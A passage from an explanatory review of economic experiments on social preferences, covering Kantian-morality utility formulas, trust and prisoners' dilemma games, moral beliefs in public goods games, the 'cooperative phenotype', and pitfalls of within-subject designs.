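| Passed on the money but would return nothing | 14% | 49% | 39% |

Many of the people who trusted but wouldn't repay trust were probably hoping to make money. The labels are rough, since more than half of the people labelled strategic were also labelled as caring about efficiency. But it is hard to dispute that some people trust for selfish reasons, and that their behaviour in the second role helps to identify them.

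### What if everyone did the same?

Economists have also tried to put payoffs and morality into one formula. They based the moral part on Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow. A Kantian player in this sense asks how much money she would get if the other player did exactly as she does. A personal norm, by contrast, can be any belief about what is right.

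Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, combined this idea with inequality aversion. Their main formula amounts to:

U = (1 − κ)·M − α·B − β·A + κ·K

M is the money she expects to get, B is how far she expects to be behind, and A is how far she expects to be ahead. K is the money she would expect to get if the other player used her strategy, and κ (kappa) is how much K matters to her.

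Dictator games can't separate this kind of morality from altruism. Suppose a moral player is equally likely to be the dictator or the recipient. If everyone gave g out of $10, she would get 10 − g half the time and g the other half. If we ignore inequality aversion and everything she can't influence, she would choose the gift that maximises v(10 − g) + κ·v(g), where v is how much she values a sum of money. An altruist who puts a weight of κ on the recipient's payoff maximises the same expression.

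The trust game can separate a person's motives. Suppose both players get 30 points if the first player doesn't invest. If she invests, both get 50 if the second player is fair, but she gets 10 and he gets 90 if he is selfish. A first player who is sure the second will be selfish expects to lose 20 points by investing. If she cares only about payoffs, it shouldn't matter to her whether the fair outcome is 50 points or 70, because she doesn't expect it to happen.

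The size of the fair outcome does matter to a Kantian who would be fair herself in the second role. Suppose her κ is one quarter and she doesn't mind being behind. She is the first player half the time, so investing loses her 10 points on average. She gives that loss a weight of three quarters, which makes it 7.5. If everyone did as she does, investing would bring her 50 points instead of 30. A quarter of that 20-point gain is 5, which is less than 7.5, so she doesn't invest. If the fair outcome is 70 points, the gain is 40 and a quarter of it is 10, so she invests.

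Van Leeuwen and Alger had 136 people at Tilburg University play 18 such games, in both roles, and say what they expected others to do. After the researchers excluded 24 people whose parameter estimates were implausibly large, the other 112 fell into two groups. About 62% disliked both being ahead and being behind, and 38% disliked only being behind. The average κ was about 0.10 in both groups.

This suggests that nearly everyone is slightly Kantian, but other comparisons give weaker support. When the researchers looked for the formula that best fitted each person, with a penalty for complexity, it included Kantian morality for only 19% of people. It included dislike of being ahead for 69%. They also used each person's choices in 17 games to predict her choices in the eighteenth:

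| Motives in the formula | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Self-interest only | 48.8% |
| Inequality aversion | 55.2% |
| Inequality aversion and Kantian morality | 55.5% |
| Inequality aversion and reciprocity | 59.1% |
| All three | 58.8% |

Adding Kantian morality therefore barely helped to predict what a person would do next. These findings about motives depend partly on the assumption that people don't mind risk. When Van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that people do mind it, the estimates of κ roughly doubled. Formulas with Kantian morality then predicted substantially better than the others if the researchers treated everyone as one type or as two. Some people who had seemed indifferent to being ahead now seemed to enjoy it.

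Predictions of dictator giving also depend on the assumed value of money. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) uses estimates from the same 136 people to predict how much they would give as dictators. This requires assuming that each extra dollar matters less than the last, because the formula would otherwise predict only gifts of nothing or half.

### Which formula wins?

In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) compared six formulas using one game with 96 students in Zurich. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 5 and the other got 50. The second player saw the first player's choice before deciding. Each student made choices for both roles and estimated how often others would cooperate as second players.

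Besides self-interest, altruism, inequality aversion and Kantian morality, they tested two versions of Charness and Rabin's formula, one with reciprocity and one without. Which formula did best depended on the scoring:

| Scoring method | Best formula |
| --- | --- |
| Share of people whose choices it can explain | Reciprocity and Kantian morality (83% each) |
| The same, minus the share of possible results it allows, with people in four groups | Kantian morality |
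| Statistical fit, treating everyone as alike | Inequality aversion |
| Statistical fit with four groups, heavier penalty for complexity | Charness and Rabin without reciprocity |
| Statistical fit with four groups, lighter penalty | Reciprocity |

The second method subtracts the share of possible results that a formula allows, because a formula that allowed every choice would fit everybody without predicting anything. Each of the four groups was made up of people who responded alike when they played second. One group, for example, always defected.

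Formulas with different names can also be very similar. Inequality aversion and the Charness-Rabin formula without reciprocity differ here only in which weights they allow. Without those limits, they would be the same formula, and it would explain 95% of the students. A comparison like this can show only which of the included formulas best summarizes the choices. Neither this experiment nor Van Leeuwen and Alger's included guilt aversion, concern for image or people's own moral beliefs.

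About 47% of students cooperated as second players when the first player had cooperated. Asked to predict this share, those who cooperated only if the first player did guessed 67% on average, while those who always defected guessed 35%. With the first group's average beliefs, a first player would expect to earn about 22 points by cooperating and about 15 by defecting. With the second group's, a first player would expect about 14 from cooperating and about 18 from defecting. These beliefs would lead the first group to cooperate as first players and the second to defect even if everyone were selfish, so a researcher who ignored beliefs could easily mistake optimism about others for kindness.

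### Moral beliefs beside payoffs

Gavassa Pérez (2022), in *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, did include moral beliefs. Participants rated the morality of every combination of contributions in two public goods games from −50 to 50. They also said how much they would contribute for each amount the other player might contribute. Other games measured how much they cared about inequality, the total payoff, the worse-off person and reciprocity.

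In one public goods game, each token contributed returned 0.6 tokens to the contributor, so a selfish player would give nothing. In the other, it returned 1.2 tokens, so even a selfish player would give everything. Three motives helped explain contributions in both games: avoiding actions the players considered blameworthy, disliking inequality, and caring about the worse-off player. Wanting to act in praiseworthy ways helped explain contributions only in the second game.

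This is some of the best evidence on Capraro and Perc's claim that personal norms explain unselfishness better than social preferences do. Moral beliefs and preferences over payoffs both predicted behaviour. The two may overlap, since a person who dislikes inequality may also blame people for causing it.

### Is there one generous trait?

If the same people are generous in every game, a single trait might explain their generosity. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found that people who gave more in the dictator game also tended to cooperate and to return trust in other games, a tendency they called the "cooperative phenotype". *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) found positive correlations between people's behaviour in such games among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Behaviour was also about equally stable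 over time in Norway and the United States, the only two countries where the researchers could check.

The tendency to punish unfairness seems to be separate from the tendency to cooperate. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* (2017) applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies that could explain many correlations, to 12 measures of behaviour. Donating, trusting, returning trust and contributing to a common pot were linked to one factor. Paying to punish and rejecting low offers were linked to a second, and each group of behaviours was only weakly related to the other group's factor. *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* (2021) found the same split, with dictators' gifts in the cooperative group. *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (2023) found it again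 in an English-speaking sample outside the United States and Europe.

People who punish do not always cooperate, either. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, describes a one-shot public goods game by Weber and colleagues in which people who contributed nothing punished as much as those who contributed.

This is a problem for inequality aversion as well as for the moral preference hypothesis. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people dislike being behind at least as much as they dislike being ahead. If so, dictators who give because they dislike being ahead should be especially likely to reject low offers. In Van Leeuwen and Alger's estimates, people with a stronger dislike of being ahead tended to have a slightly weaker dislike of being behind.

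However, the cooperative factor doesn't reveal a motive. Someone who cares about others, follows a norm of sharing or tries to please experimenters could be generous in all these games. The factor also includes trusting and making generous ultimatum offers, both of which can be selfish.

### The trouble with watching one person many times

A person who makes many choices may not treat each one as if it were her only choice. After giving generously, she may feel entitled to keep the money next time, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Rating how moral a choice is may also affect what she then chooses. If she sees several versions of a game, she may work out what the researchers are comparing.

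Researchers usually vary the order of the tasks. Espín and colleagues used 24 orders, and Van Leeuwen and Alger shuffled all 18 games. Gavassa Pérez varied whether moral ratings came before or after contributions, but always measured social preferences last. Drouvelis and Marx looked for order and experimenter demand effects and found neither. Varying the order protects comparisons between games, because each game comes early for some people and late for others. The estimate for any one person can still be biased, because each person plays the games in only one order.

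Experiments that show each person only one version avoid this problem but can compare only averages. Suppose half of dictators would give $2 in the plain game and $3.33 when the experimenter doubles their gifts, while the other half insist on equality and would give $5 in the first and $3.33 in the second. The average gift would fall only from $3.50 to $3.33, although each dictator's gift would change by more than a dollar.

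An average can also suggest a motive that nobody in the group has. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues note that experiments on warm glow usually produced a single measure of crowding out. When the experimenter gives the stranger $4, Ana reduces her gift by $2.40, Beth by nothing and Carla by $4. The average reduction is $2.13, or 53% of the experimenter's $4. That average looks like the behaviour of a mixed giver, although none of the three is a mixed giver.
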